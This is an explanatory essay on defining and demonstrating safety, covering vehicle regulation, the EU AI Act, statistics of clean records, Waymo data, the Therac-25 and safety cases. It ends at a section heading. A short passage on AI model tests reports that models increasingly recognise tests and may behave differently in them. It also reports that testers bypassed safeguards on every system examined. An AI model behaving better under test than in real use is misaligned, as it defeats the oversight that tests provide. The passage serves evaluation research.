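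Requirements on means are easier to check, but they depend on the rule-writer picking the right means. American vehicle standards consist largely of tests for particular features, such as tyre-pressure warnings and crash protection. Many of the test procedures require a driver's seat and a steering wheel, so makers of cars without them must request exemptions. Koopman and Widen warn that a company concerned only with compliance has a strong incentive to choose the cheapest interpretation of each definition.

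Management requirements suit products that change faster than the rules. But they can lead to the problem Rae and Provan describe, in which evidence that safety work was done replaces evidence that anyone is safer.

Who bears the burden of proof depends on the legal system as well as the type of requirement. In Europe, a carmaker needs government approval before selling a model. In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator usually acts only after complaints or injuries accumulate. A rule against "unreasonable risk" therefore requires a European carmaker to prove that its car is safe enough, but requires the American regulator to find the defect.

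### Rules for automated vehicles in 2026

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle rules adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving, with support from the European Union, China, Japan, Britain, Canada and the United States. According to the UN News article *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must show that the system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human. They must also run an audited safety management system, prove that their test environments are credible, record safety data in the car and keep monitoring performance on the road.

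These rules set one requirement on results, several on management, and comparatively few on means. In a session record published by GlobalAutoRegs, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with a pass mark. This leaves manufacturers free to choose their technology. It also means that each manufacturer writes the argument for its own car's safety, and the authorities need enough expertise to find flaws in it.

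The forum prepared the rules in two legal forms. One is a global technical regulation, which each country has to put into effect through its own law, according to the law firm Sidley's briefing *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026). The other is a UN Regulation, under which countries recognise one another's approvals. In a formal notice, the United Nations (2026) said it had received the UN Regulation's text on 28 July and gave countries six months to object, so the regulation can't take effect before early 2027. China is also writing mandatory national standards with more detailed technical requirements, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026).

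A rule against unreasonable risk needs a benchmark for what counts as unreasonable. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) found that under earlier UN and EU rules, a risk is unreasonable if it exceeds that of a "competently and carefully driven manual vehicle". Neither set of rules defines safety or risk itself.

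German rules are less consistent. One passage requires the authorities to withdraw a permit if they cannot rule out danger to life and limb, a standard no car on a public road could meet. Another allows the ordinary risk of local traffic. Nolte and colleagues also found that the rules require a car to be as good as human drivers in one passage and better than them in another.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles that will make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". Nolte and colleagues knew of no detailed rules under the Act when they reviewed it.

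A careful and competent driver is a stricter benchmark than an average one. Suppose drunk, distracted or reckless drivers cause a third of road deaths while driving a small share of the miles. The death rate for everyone else is then about two thirds of the average, so a robotaxi that matched the average would fail to meet the benchmark. The benchmark also applies to single decisions. A court doesn't need the fleet's record to ask whether a careful driver would have turned in front of an oncoming car.

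American practice uses a different test. Koopman and Widen explain that whether a risk is unreasonable depends on the likelihood and severity of harm, but also on the product's usefulness and whether a better design was feasible. The level of risk considered acceptable can therefore rise with the benefits, as with the dying patient's operation.

The car industry's own method for setting integrity levels has a different gap. Under the functional safety standard ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazard by its severity, how often people face it, and how well someone, usually the driver, could control the situation. A driverless car has to control the situation itself and detect when conditions, such as a sudden downpour, exceed what it can handle.

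### What a total leaves out

Koopman and Widen, an engineer and a law professor, argue that comparing total harm with that of human drivers is necessary but not sufficient. They imagine a fleet that halves road deaths but harms only children getting on or off school buses. In another example, pedestrian deaths fall by 90%, but every remaining death happens because a car rolled through a stop sign.

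The school bus example is about shifting risk. A fleet could halve total road deaths while doubling deaths among pedestrians, who may not benefit from the fleet. Koopman and Widen want no net transfer of risk to vulnerable groups. They note that 11 of the 74 incidents reported by the San Francisco fire department happened around the Tenderloin, a small, poor district that needs the emergency services more than most.

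The stop sign example is about negligence. Courts don't excuse a driver for negligently killing someone because the driver has saved other lives. Koopman and Widen think the same should hold for computer drivers, with the manufacturer responsible. American regulators already treat some conduct this way. Tesla had to recall cars whose software let them roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour, and the regulator did not first have to show that this raised the total number of crashes.

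Averages are also a poor guide to how bad the worst day could be. Human drivers seldom all make the same mistake at once, but a faulty software update could affect every car in a fleet. That would be a common-cause failure on a much larger scale than one involving two valves. In San Francisco, a concert overloaded the mobile network and stranded a line of robotaxis.

Koopman and Widen propose to define acceptable safety as meeting a set of constraints, only one of which limits total risk. Nolte and colleagues reply that existing definitions of risk are already broad enough to cover these constraints, if people count violations of other values as harm. That would make the definition tidier, but a regulator who added all harms into one total could still accept more pedestrian deaths in exchange for fewer passenger deaths, which the separate constraints rule out.

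A limit for each group fits easily within the freedom definition, because HSE already sets limits for individuals as well as for society. The duty to stop at a stop sign is harder to fit, since a car that rolls through an empty junction harms nobody. The duty still protects a pedestrian whom the cameras have missed, because it doesn't depend on the same estimate as the rest of the car's decisions. Koopman and Widen suggest a similar rule for fire engines, under which a robotaxi would leave the lane whenever one approached with its siren on, however low the software estimated the risk of a collision.

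Constraints can also lead to more deaths. In a 2017 study for the research organisation RAND, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves argued against waiting for nearly perfect self-driving cars when cars slightly safer than human drivers could already save lives. Koopman and Widen accept that a ban on shifting risk may limit the benefits of the technology. Requiring cars to stop fully at stop signs has very little downside, so the case for that constraint is strong. The case for a ban on shifting risk is weaker when it would keep a fleet off the road that would save 900 lives overall but kill 100 more pedestrians. But a pattern of deaths often points to a fault that engineers can find, and the company can then fix the car instead of asking the public to accept the tradeoff.

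### The EU AI Act

The main safety duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems, including AI for hiring, credit scoring and emergency patient triage. The Act covers harm to health, safety and fundamental rights, so a triage tool that made psychiatric patients wait longer could breach it even if no one was injured. Most of the Act does not apply directly to cars, which have their own approval rules.

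Article 9 follows the freedom definition. The provider (the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and sells it under its own name) must reduce the risks until the residual risk from each hazard and from the whole system is acceptable. The required steps are close to the ISO/IEC order. The provider must first remove or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, then add measures to control the rest, and then give users information and, where appropriate, training. The Act sets no figure for acceptable risk. For triage and most of the other listed uses, providers may assess their own systems before sale, although a tool that also counts as a medical device may need outside approval.

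Other articles require protection. Under Article 14, people must be able to oversee the system while it is in use, which includes understanding its limits, staying alert to automation bias, overruling it and stopping it. Article 15 requires accuracy, robustness against errors and faults, and security against attackers. Providers must monitor how their systems perform after sale, and the organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

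These duties settle the question about the two hospitals in the first section. One has a nurse who checks the tool, and the other has a more accurate tool and no check. Both have the same residual risk, so under Article 9 that risk is either acceptable at both or unacceptable at both. But only the hospital with the nurse meets the duty of human oversight. The Act lets the amount of oversight vary with the risk, so the other hospital might meet the duty with a lighter check than the nurse's, but it would still need some check.

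This rule is useful because a nurse may catch kinds of mistakes that nobody measured. But checking rankings takes time from the nurse's other work, and the Act doesn't specify what share of mistakes the overseer must catch. A hospital could appoint someone who has the right training and authority but approves nearly every ranking. Functional safety would set the required share by working backwards from the acceptable risk, as in the earlier calculation, where the hospital's checks could miss at most 1 wrong ranking in 20. The Act requires both an acceptable risk and human oversight, but it doesn't require anyone to calculate how many mistakes the overseer must catch to keep the risk acceptable.

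Technical standards could require that calculation. Once the European Commission has published the reference of a European standard written for the Act, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the duties it covers. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed their original deadline of April 2025 for these standards. They released the first draft, on quality management, for public comment that October, when their standards on risk management, human oversight and robustness were still unfinished.

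The delay was one of the Commission's main reasons for proposing to postpone the duties. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, moved their start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as triage and hiring. For AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts and medical devices, it moved the start from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

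## How each kind of safety can be shown

Once the EU's duties for high-risk AI apply, the provider of a triage tool will have to show that the remaining risk is acceptable and that staff can oversee the tool. It takes a surprisingly long time to prove anything about rare harm from a record of how often patients are harmed, although such a record measures what everyone wants to avoid more directly than a test of the nurses does.

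### What a clean record proves

Suppose a hospital uses the tool on n patients and none of them suffers a dangerous delay. If every patient runs the same small risk p, independently of the others, the chance of such a clean record is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

The higher p is, the less likely a long clean record becomes. Statisticians usually reject a value of p if it would give the observed record less than a 5% chance. The highest value that survives satisfies

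(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

Zero events in n trials show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is at most about 3/n. This means that if the true rate were above 3/n, n trials would produce no events less than 5% of the time. The 95% is not the probability that the tool is safe, which would also depend on what people knew about it beforehand.

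To show that at most 2 patients in 10,000 suffer a dangerous delay, the hospital would need 15,000 patients in a row without one. The hospital sees that many in six weeks, but the small clinic with 200 emergency patients a month would need more than six years. Even a tool that just meets the limit, causing exactly 2 dangerous delays per 10,000 patients, would cause an average of three among 15,000 and pass this test only one time in twenty.

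Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for RAND, applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. In 2013 there were 1.09 road deaths for every 100 million miles that Americans drove. To show with 95% confidence that its cars do no worse, a company would have to drive

3 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. Injuries happen about 70 times as often as deaths, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to match the human rate of reported injuries.

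Even very good cars will eventually be in a fatal crash, and the company then has to compare their death rate with that of human drivers. Suppose a fleet really has 20% fewer deaths per mile. To have an 80% chance of proving at the same level of confidence that the fleet is safer, the company would need 11 billion miles of driving, which would take the hundred cars about 500 years. The human rate, which had already fallen from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994, would change in the meantime. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives alone could not show before the cars went on sale that they were safe enough.

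### What the robotaxi record shows

Robotaxi companies have since covered such distances with paying passengers. Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project, publishes its mileage and compares its crashes with those of human drivers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, made its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). It used the crash reports that companies must file with the government and included only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police.

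| | Waymo | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Miles without a human driver | 271.3 million, up to June 2026 | About 50 million, 2021 to 2024 |
| Comparison group | Human drivers on surface streets in the same areas | Human drivers in the same urban areas over 222 billion miles, without freeways |
| Crashes with any injury | 82% fewer | 81% fewer |
| Other results | 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death | 68% fewer crashes of the kind people report to the police |
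| Fatal crashes | Not counted separately | None |

The two injury results are close even though the studies deal differently with the many human crashes that nobody reports. Waymo adds an estimate of unreported injury crashes to the human total, while Teoh and colleagues remove minor incidents from Waymo's total. Because the results agree, the large difference between Waymo and human drivers is unlikely to come from how either study counted crashes.

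Deaths are another matter. In the areas that Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. Over Waymo's 50 million miles, that rate would give 1.1 fatal crashes. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would still have had a one in three chance of a clean record:

e^(−1.1) ≈ 0.33.

By the 3/n rule, Waymo's true rate could have been as high as 6 per 100 million miles, almost three times the human rate.

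By June 2026, Waymo had driven almost exactly the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's first calculation, but that calculation assumes no deaths, and a Waymo had been involved in a fatal crash. According to Humanoid Liability's *waymo 2025 incident tracker*, a car travelling at about 95 miles per hour hit several stopped vehicles in San Francisco in January 2025, including an empty Waymo, and killed a man. The Waymo was not at fault, but the comparisons with human drivers include every crash a vehicle is in, whoever caused it, because police data on human drivers do the same. One death raises the required distance from 275 million to about 435 million miles. Waymo considers its mileage too small for a statistical finding about deaths.

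The results for serious injury give some reason to expect fewer deaths. Waymo's figures imply about 3 crashes with serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had 58. Crashes that injure people badly are often like the ones that kill them, so a fleet that avoids serious injuries probably avoids many deaths too. But a technology could prevent most serious injuries and still fail in a few ways that kill, for example by not braking for an unfamiliar obstacle at full speed.

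Some of the difference also has little to do with driving. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the crashes Teoh and colleagues counted had nobody inside, so fewer people could get hurt. The human figures include drunk and distracted drivers, so we can't use them to compare Waymo with the careful and competent driver in British law. Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. The fact that Waymo's cars are newer explains little of the difference, however. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, done with the insurer Swiss Re, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than human drivers of recent models.

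None of this applies to other companies, most of which don't publish their mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types instead, which requires no mileage and so covers every company that files reports. This method can show that a relatively small share of a fleet's crashes happen at intersections, but not that the fleet crashes less overall. Even Waymo's figures are an average over many past versions of its software, so a fault in last week's update would hardly affect them.

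A record of injuries can also miss a failure that many people have already seen. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* describes Waymo cars that drove past stopped school buses that had their red lights flashing and stop arms out. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 and reported no collisions. On 6 November 2026, the American road safety regulator began to examine whether the fix had worked, because most of the reported incidents happened after the date Waymo said every car had it. These incidents don't add to the injury figures, but each was a failure of protection, because children getting off a bus rely on cars stopping.

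### The Therac-25

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine for cancer, is a well-known case of misplaced trust in a clean safety record. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) began selling it in 1982, and eleven went into use in the United States and Canada. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed its history in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

The machine could treat patients with electrons or with X-rays. For electrons, it used a weak beam, which magnets spread over the treatment area. For X-rays, it aimed a beam about a hundred times stronger at a metal target, and a filter behind the target evened out the X-rays. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each kind of treatment. If the strong beam came on while the turntable was in the electron position, nothing would weaken it before it reached the patient.

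An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits to monitor the beam and mechanical interlocks to prevent this by keeping the beam off unless the machine was set up correctly. AECL reused parts of the older software in the Therac-25 but left out many of these devices and gave their job to the software. AECL's 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors, on the grounds that extensive testing and use had reduced them and that software does not wear out. In the analysis, AECL put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion but did not explain where the figure came from.

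The software had a fault that fast typing triggered. If an operator entered "x" for X-rays and then changed it to "e" for electrons within about eight seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets, one part of the program registered the correction but another did not. The screen showed an electron treatment, but the machine fired the strong beam with the turntable in the electron position. Because this was a design fault, it occurred every time someone typed that way and at no other time.

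A cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, had treated more than 500 patients with its Therac-25 over two years without an overdose. By the 3/n rule, that record shows only that the risk per patient was below about 1 in 170. On 21 March 1986, an experienced operator typed "x" (for X-ray) by mistake, quickly changed it to "e" (for electron) and started the treatment. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which its documentation barely explained. The dose reading was far too low, so the operator pressed the key to continue, and the beam hit the patient a second time. He had received roughly a hundred times the intended dose, and he died five months later.

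AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day and couldn't reproduce the malfunction. The company said the machine could not overdose a patient, and the centre put it back into use. On 11 April the same thing happened to a second patient, who died three weeks later. This time the hospital's physicist took the machine out of service and worked with the operator to repeat the error. After practising the data entry until it was fast enough, they could produce Malfunction 54 at will.

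The Therac-20 had the same fault. A physicist at a teaching hospital in Chicago had noticed that the machine blew fuses more often whenever a new group of students started using it, because they entered data in unusual ways. The hardware had been shutting off the beam, so nobody was hurt and there was no reason to suspect the software. If the interlocks on such a machine stop 999 of every 1,000 dangerous beams, the software will look a thousand times safer than it is to anyone judging it by the machine's accident record.

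The Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, killing at least three. The last accident had a different cause, a counter that returned to zero on every 256th pass and made the program skip a check of the machine's position. AECL eventually added independent hardware that could shut off the beam whatever the software did.

AECL treated the earlier machines' record as evidence about the software alone, although it was evidence about the software and the interlocks together. Asking what would protect a patient if the program was wrong would have shown that the new machine relied mostly on that same program.

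### Testing protection on purpose

The physicist in Tyler found the fault by deliberately creating the situation that triggered it. Engineers test shutdown systems the same way. They raise the pressure or feed the sensor a false reading, then count how often the valve fails to open or close.

Testing the protection is much faster than waiting for accidents. By the 3/n rule, it would take 300,000 vessel-years without an accident to show that the pressure vessel in the earlier example meets its limit of 0.00001 accidents a year. Its protection must fail on no more than 1 demand in 10,000, which engineers can demonstrate with 30,000 successful tests. If they use two layers that each fail at most once in 100 demands, 300 successful tests of each are enough, provided the layers fail independently. Testing each layer separately can't show this, so some tests have to strain both layers at once.

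The hospital can test its staff by planting wrong rankings among the tool's real ones, with a second clinician ready to correct them before any patient has to wait. Staff must miss no more than 1 wrong ranking in 20, and catching all of 60 planted errors would show this with 95% confidence. The tool makes about ten dangerous mistakes a month, so 60 real ones would take about six months to occur, and staff would learn about those they missed only after a patient had got worse.

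Carmakers can create rare demands in simulation. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Each of these tests provides more evidence about fatal crashes than a million uneventful miles. But the tests cover only situations in which people failed, and a computer may fail in situations that people find easy.

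### What a test can miss

A test shows how protection performs under the conditions of the test. When AECL's engineers tested the Therac-25, they did not type as fast as the operator in Tyler. If the hospital plants all its errors on weekday afternoons, it will learn nothing about the night shift, when its nurses caught only half the errors. Staff who know they are being tested may also check more carefully than usual, so the hospital should spread the planted errors over several months and not announce them.

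Developers can't write a test for a hazard that nobody has thought of. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi following an articulated bus. Its software tracked the front half of the bus but ignored the back half, and the robotaxi hit the back half. Under ISO 21448, the car industry's standard for such problems, developers should keep searching for unknown dangerous situations until the remaining risk is reasonable, so they have to judge how many they haven't found.

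A method that I. J. Good developed from an idea of Alan Turing's roughly estimates the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind. If testers have recorded 100 failures, and 20 of them are each the only one of their kind, that chance is about 20%. A developer whose tests keep turning up new kinds of failure should therefore expect more of them in use. The estimate works only if the tests resemble real use, and it doesn't measure how serious the new failures will be.

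Opponents choose their requests deliberately, and one who finds a wording that gets past an AI model's filter can reuse it or pass it on. Against them, the share of harmful requests that the filter stops in a test matters less than how much skill and time it takes to find a failure.

### Tests of AI models

Tests of an AI model's dangerous abilities check whether it could help someone do serious harm if nothing stopped it, and therefore whether there is a hazard. Tests of its safeguards measure how well they protect against that harm.

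The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, published results of both kinds in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. Models completed apprentice-level hacking tasks about half the time, up from roughly one time in ten in early 2024. A developer that argued in early 2024 that its model was too weak to help a hacker could not have relied on the same argument for its next models.

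Such tests are better at showing that a model has an ability than that it lacks one, because a model may fail a task only because the testers did not find the right instructions or tools. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026 by a large group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in making biological weapons. The companies could not show that the hazard was absent, so they had to rely on protection against it.

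AISI measures that protection by the time its experts need to get past it. They succeeded with every system they tested. For two models released six months apart, they needed about 10 minutes for the earlier one and more than seven hours for the later one. This large improvement probably stops most casual attempts, but seven hours is not much for a determined group, and the figure doesn't directly estimate how many attackers would succeed.

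The 2026 report also found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, which undermines statistics based on tests. If a model behaves well in 1,000 tests, the 3/n rule puts its rate of bad behaviour at no more than 0.3%, provided that it would behave the same way outside the tests. If it recognised 900 of them as tests and behaved differently as a result, only the other 100 are informative, and the limit rises to 3%. Testers usually don't know which 100 those are. They can make their tests more realistic or examine samples of real use, but real use provides evidence only after release.

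### Joining the evidence in a safety case

A safety case combines such evidence in one argument. Koopman and Widen quote a standard for autonomous vehicles, UL 4600, which requires a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The writer of a safety case starts with a claim about the whole system and divides it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. The writer also states the assumptions the argument depends on.

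Suppose the hospital has improved its checks and wants to claim that the tool dangerously delays care for at most one critically ill patient every two months (0.5 a month). The claim applies only to the current version of the tool, with about 200 critically ill patients a month and at most forty people in the waiting room. It depends on two other claims, one about the tool and one about the protection.

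| Claim | Evidence | Result | Upper limit with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool ranks few critically ill patients too low | The tool's rankings for 2,000 past patients who were critically ill | 100 wrong, or 5% | 5.9% |
| Staff correct nearly all of these rankings in time | 300 planted errors, spread over all shifts | 6 missed, or 2% | 4% |

The best estimate and the cautious estimate, which uses both upper limits, are

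200 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.2 patients a month

200 × 0.059 × 0.04 ≈ 0.47 patients a month.

Even the cautious figure is below the limit of 0.5. Here a test of protection supports a claim about freedom from unacceptable risk, which is how Habli relates the two. Neither row is enough on its own, and someone still has to justify the limit to the people it affects.

The case should then say how the hospital will check it against what happens. Three months without a dangerous delay would show, by the 3/n rule, that the rate is at most 1 a month. This is twice the limit, so the record is weaker evidence than the tests, but the record doesn't depend on the assumption that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. If two patients suffered dangerous delays in the first month, the hospital should suspect that assumption before it blames bad luck, because at the estimated rate of 0.2 a month the chance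 of two or more is below 2%. Similarly, Waymo uses a safety case to decide whether a new version is safe enough to release, and road data to check afterwards whether its way of deciding works.

The hospital's confidence in the whole claim is lower than the 95% in the table. Each upper limit has a 5% chance of being too low, so the chance that at least one is too low could be as high as 10%. If the team also sees a 10% chance that the planted errors were easier to spot than real ones, it can be only about 80% confident in the claim. Planting hundreds more errors would narrow the limits but wouldn't change that second 10%. To reduce it, the hospital would have to compare the planted errors with real ones that staff missed.

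These percentages also don't account for who writes the case. UL 4600 lets the author decide what counts as acceptably safe, so a reader has to examine the main claim as well as the evidence for it. The author usually wants the system approved and may look mainly for evidence in its favour. A reviewer with no stake in the result should therefore look for ways the claim could be false even if all the evidence is correct.

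In September 2006, a Nimrod patrol aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, completed the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the case had missed the danger of fuel reaching a very hot pipe. The people responsible for the case had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had been flying for more than thirty years.

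## Adjusting protection as conditions change

Even a sound safety case goes out of date. The hospital's case for its triage tool assumes about 200 critically ill patients a month and at most forty people in the waiting room, and one bad flu season could make both assumptions false. Habli writes that protective capability is "often achieved through constant technological and social adjustments". Some protection, such as a thick wall around a boiler, needs little attention, but protection against harm from AI usually depends on software, staff and users, all of which keep changing.

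### Protection as a feedback loop

Safety can be managed with a feedback loop, like the one a thermostat uses when it compares a room's temperature with the chosen setting and turns on the heating if the room is too cold. Monitoring measures how far the actual risk is from the acceptable level, and protective measures close the gap. Both of Habli's definitions have a place in this loop, because freedom from unacceptable risk is the target and protection is what people adjust to reach it.

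In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen also contrasted feedback with planning based on last year's results. Such planning can cope only with disturbances that the planners predicted.

A fixed level of protection may not be enough when conditions change. Suppose a company sells an AI model to chemists, and 100 times a year a user asks it for help poisoning someone. The safeguards fail 1% of the time, so about one such request a year gets through, and the regulator accepts this. If the number of dangerous requests then doubles every six months, the number that get through will double too unless the safeguards improve.

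| Time | Dangerous requests a year | Get through if 1% of checks fail | Failure rate that keeps the number at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 1 | 1% |
| 6 months | 200 | 2 | 0.5% |
| 1 year | 400 | 4 | 0.25% |
| 18 months | 800 | 8 | 0.125% |
| 2 years | 1,600 | 16 | about 0.06% |

After two years the safeguards work exactly as well as they did at the start, but 16 requests a year get through. To stay at the target, the company has to cut the failure rate to about 0.06%.

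It would notice the problem late if it counted only failures, since, as Rasmussen wrote, "No control system will perform better than its measuring channel." Over the first six months it should expect 0.7 failures, compared with 0.5 if the number of requests had stayed the same, which is too small a difference to detect. But it should also expect 72 dangerous requests instead of 50, which is a fairly clear sign of growth.

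Delay matters as well. Suppose the company always matches its safeguards perfectly to the number of requests it measured L months earlier. The requests have grown since then, so the number that get through each year is

2^(L/6).

A six-month delay results in 2 failures a year, and a one-year delay results in 4. A company that always makes the right correction a year late therefore has four times the accepted number of failures for as long as the growth continues.

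The people in the loop also need the means to act. Rasmussen asked whether everyone who controls a hazard has a usable target, can see the actual conditions, knows how to correct them, and has the resources and will to do so. A triage nurse may see every wrong ranking but be unable to fix the tool because only the vendor can change it.

### Why constant work is hard to see

The idea that safety takes continuous work is older than AI. The organisational psychologist Karl Weick called reliability a "dynamic non-event", meaning that nothing bad happens because people keep making small corrections. *Safety Culture*, a glossary from the US Department of Energy, applies the phrase to safety and draws on a later book by Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe. The glossary explains that when one part of a system changes, other parts have to change to compensate.

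Weick developed the idea in a 1987 article, using examples from air traffic control and NASA. According to AHRQ PSNet's summary, *Organizational culture as a source of high reliability* (2019), Weick wanted organisations to match the growing complexity of their technology with better communication and sensible delegation.

These corrections leave little trace. In a lecture, Hollnagel (2017) quoted the explanation that people often don't know how many mistakes they could have made. On a night when no patient is badly delayed, the hospital's incident log is empty, even though a nurse moved two patients up the queue and called in a colleague when the waiting room filled. A manager who reads only the log could conclude that the night shift has staff to spare.

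### How work drifts towards danger

Rasmussen explained what follows from decisions like that one. People have some freedom in how they do their work, within three limits. If the work costs too much, the company fails. If it takes too much effort, the staff can't keep it up. If they take too many shortcuts, somebody gets hurt. Managers try to cut costs and staff try to save effort, so over time the work tends to drift towards the third limit.

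Several layers of protection can hide this drift, because breaking one of them has no visible effect. The hospital averages one badly delayed patient a month with its original checks. If staff drop the half-hour recheck of waiting patients, the average rises to two. But even when the average is one, about one month in four has two or more badly delayed patients, so nobody would be alarmed.

Rasmussen's main example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. Decisions about the ship's stability, its cargo, the number of passengers, the harbour, the timetable and the crew's working pattern contributed to the accident. Different people made these decisions at different times, each trying to save money or time, and none could see how the decisions combined. Rasmussen thought an extra precaution against the last mistake would very likely have only postponed such an accident until something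 else triggered it.

One accident can't establish that, since people reconstructing a disaster will always find earlier decisions that contributed. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* describes a computer simulation that reproduces the drift under pressure to perform better. The simulation shows that the explanation is consistent, but not how common such drift is in real companies.

Rasmussen argues that safety campaigns work only while someone keeps pushing them, because the pressure to save money never stops. The more promising approach is to show people where the limit is and let them practise working near it. In the hospital, a screen could show how many patients have waited more than half an hour without a second look. Staff would then see the same evening that the check was lapsing, rather than finding out when a patient suffered.

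### Safety-I and Safety-II

Erik Hollnagel, a Danish safety researcher, proposed changing what safety means. *From Safety-I to Safety-II* (Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite, 2015) uses "Safety-I" for the view that safety means as few things as possible going wrong. In "Safety-II", it means as many things as possible going right, or the ability to succeed under varying conditions.

Their first main argument is that if a task fails once in 10,000 attempts, investigators study the one failure and ignore the 9,999 successes, although the successes could show how people keep the task safe. Their second is that if safety is the absence of accidents, a perfectly safe hospital has nothing to measure, so its managers will struggle to justify further spending on safety.

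On this account, things usually go right because people adjust their work to the conditions, not because they follow instructions exactly. A hospital that focuses only on preventing failures may accidentally prevent those adjustments too. Suppose a nurse wrongly overrules the triage tool and a patient dies. If the hospital then forbids nurses to overrule the tool, it prevents that mistake but also stops them from correcting the eight dangerous rankings they now correct every month.

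Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who co-wrote the Therac-25 investigation, rejects both the history and the definition. In *Safety III* (2020), she argues that Safety-I bears little or no resemblance to what safety engineers have done for at least 70 years. In a newer paper on health care, *Safety-III* (2026), she points out that hospitals don't wait for a crisis to introduce infection control.

Leveson also considers "going right" too vague to guide anyone. A chemical plant can meet its daily production quota, which is something going right, while releasing more poison into the surrounding area. If "going right" means that no accident happens, it is the same as not going wrong, and Safety-II adds nothing to the definition. Leveson prefers to define safety as freedom from losses that the people affected find unacceptable, and to design the whole system, including its managers and regulators,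 to control the hazards that could cause those losses.

Leveson's most serious objection is that learning from success leads to overconfidence. A long run without accidents may only mean that the dangerous conditions have not come up yet, as with the Therac-25's software.

Hollnagel and colleagues have a partial answer on the history. Their Safety-I includes acting on an identified risk before anyone is hurt, so infection control fits within it. They also want to combine the two views rather than abandon existing methods. Leveson has the better case on the definition, but Safety-II is still useful as advice to study ordinary work as well as accidents. A hospital can study how its nurses catch errors on quiet nights and still prepare for a failure it has never seen.

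The evidence doesn't settle which approach prevents more harm. Leveson cites the large fall in aviation accidents and a 2014 US government report that credited progress in health care to redesigned systems, such as new payment incentives and better sharing of information. Both examples support changing whole systems, but neither compares that with Safety-II, which Leveson says few organisations practise. Supporters have also had trouble applying Safety-II, which is the subject of *The problem with making Safety-II work in healthcare* (Verhagen, De Vos and Sujan, 2022). A direct test would be to introduce Safety-II methods on some wards and not others, then compare how many patients came to harm. Until there are good tests like this, Rae and colleagues' complaint about untested safety methods applies here too.

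### Technical and social adjustments

Habli's phrase covers two kinds of adjustment. One is technical and changes the system itself. A vendor can update the triage tool, add a filter or an alert, or withdraw a version that performs badly. Withdrawal can take minutes, but only if the hospital has kept its paper forms and its nurses still know how to sort patients without the tool.

An update that closes one gap may open another, because the evidence in the safety case describes the previous version. After a large update, the hospital should plant errors among the rankings again and see how many its staff catch. To detect other changes that matter, Rasmussen suggested monitoring the assumptions of a risk analysis once people have accepted it. The hospital could set an alert for when a forty-first patient enters the waiting room, a situation its evidence doesn't cover.

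Social adjustments change what people do and what others expect of them. They include training, staffing, new institutions, new laws and public judgement about which risks are acceptable. They usually take longer. Rasmussen observed in 1997 that management was changing more slowly than technology, and law more slowly still. American regulators typically needed six to ten years to write a detailed safety rule. In the worked case, dangerous requests would double twelve times in six years, from 100 a year to about 410,000.

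One way to avoid the delay is to impose a general duty. American law requires employers to provide a workplace free from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious harm, and lets them work out how. People who know the workplace can then adjust the details without waiting for a new law. Critics worried that this left too much to the companies, so governments often also required companies to document and disclose what they were doing. The EU AI Act's monitoring duties for high-risk systems are based on much the same idea.

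The two kinds of adjustment often depend on each other. A new alert protects patients only after someone has trained the nurses to respond to it, and the training is useless if the vendor later changes what the alert means.

### When moving the target is an excuse

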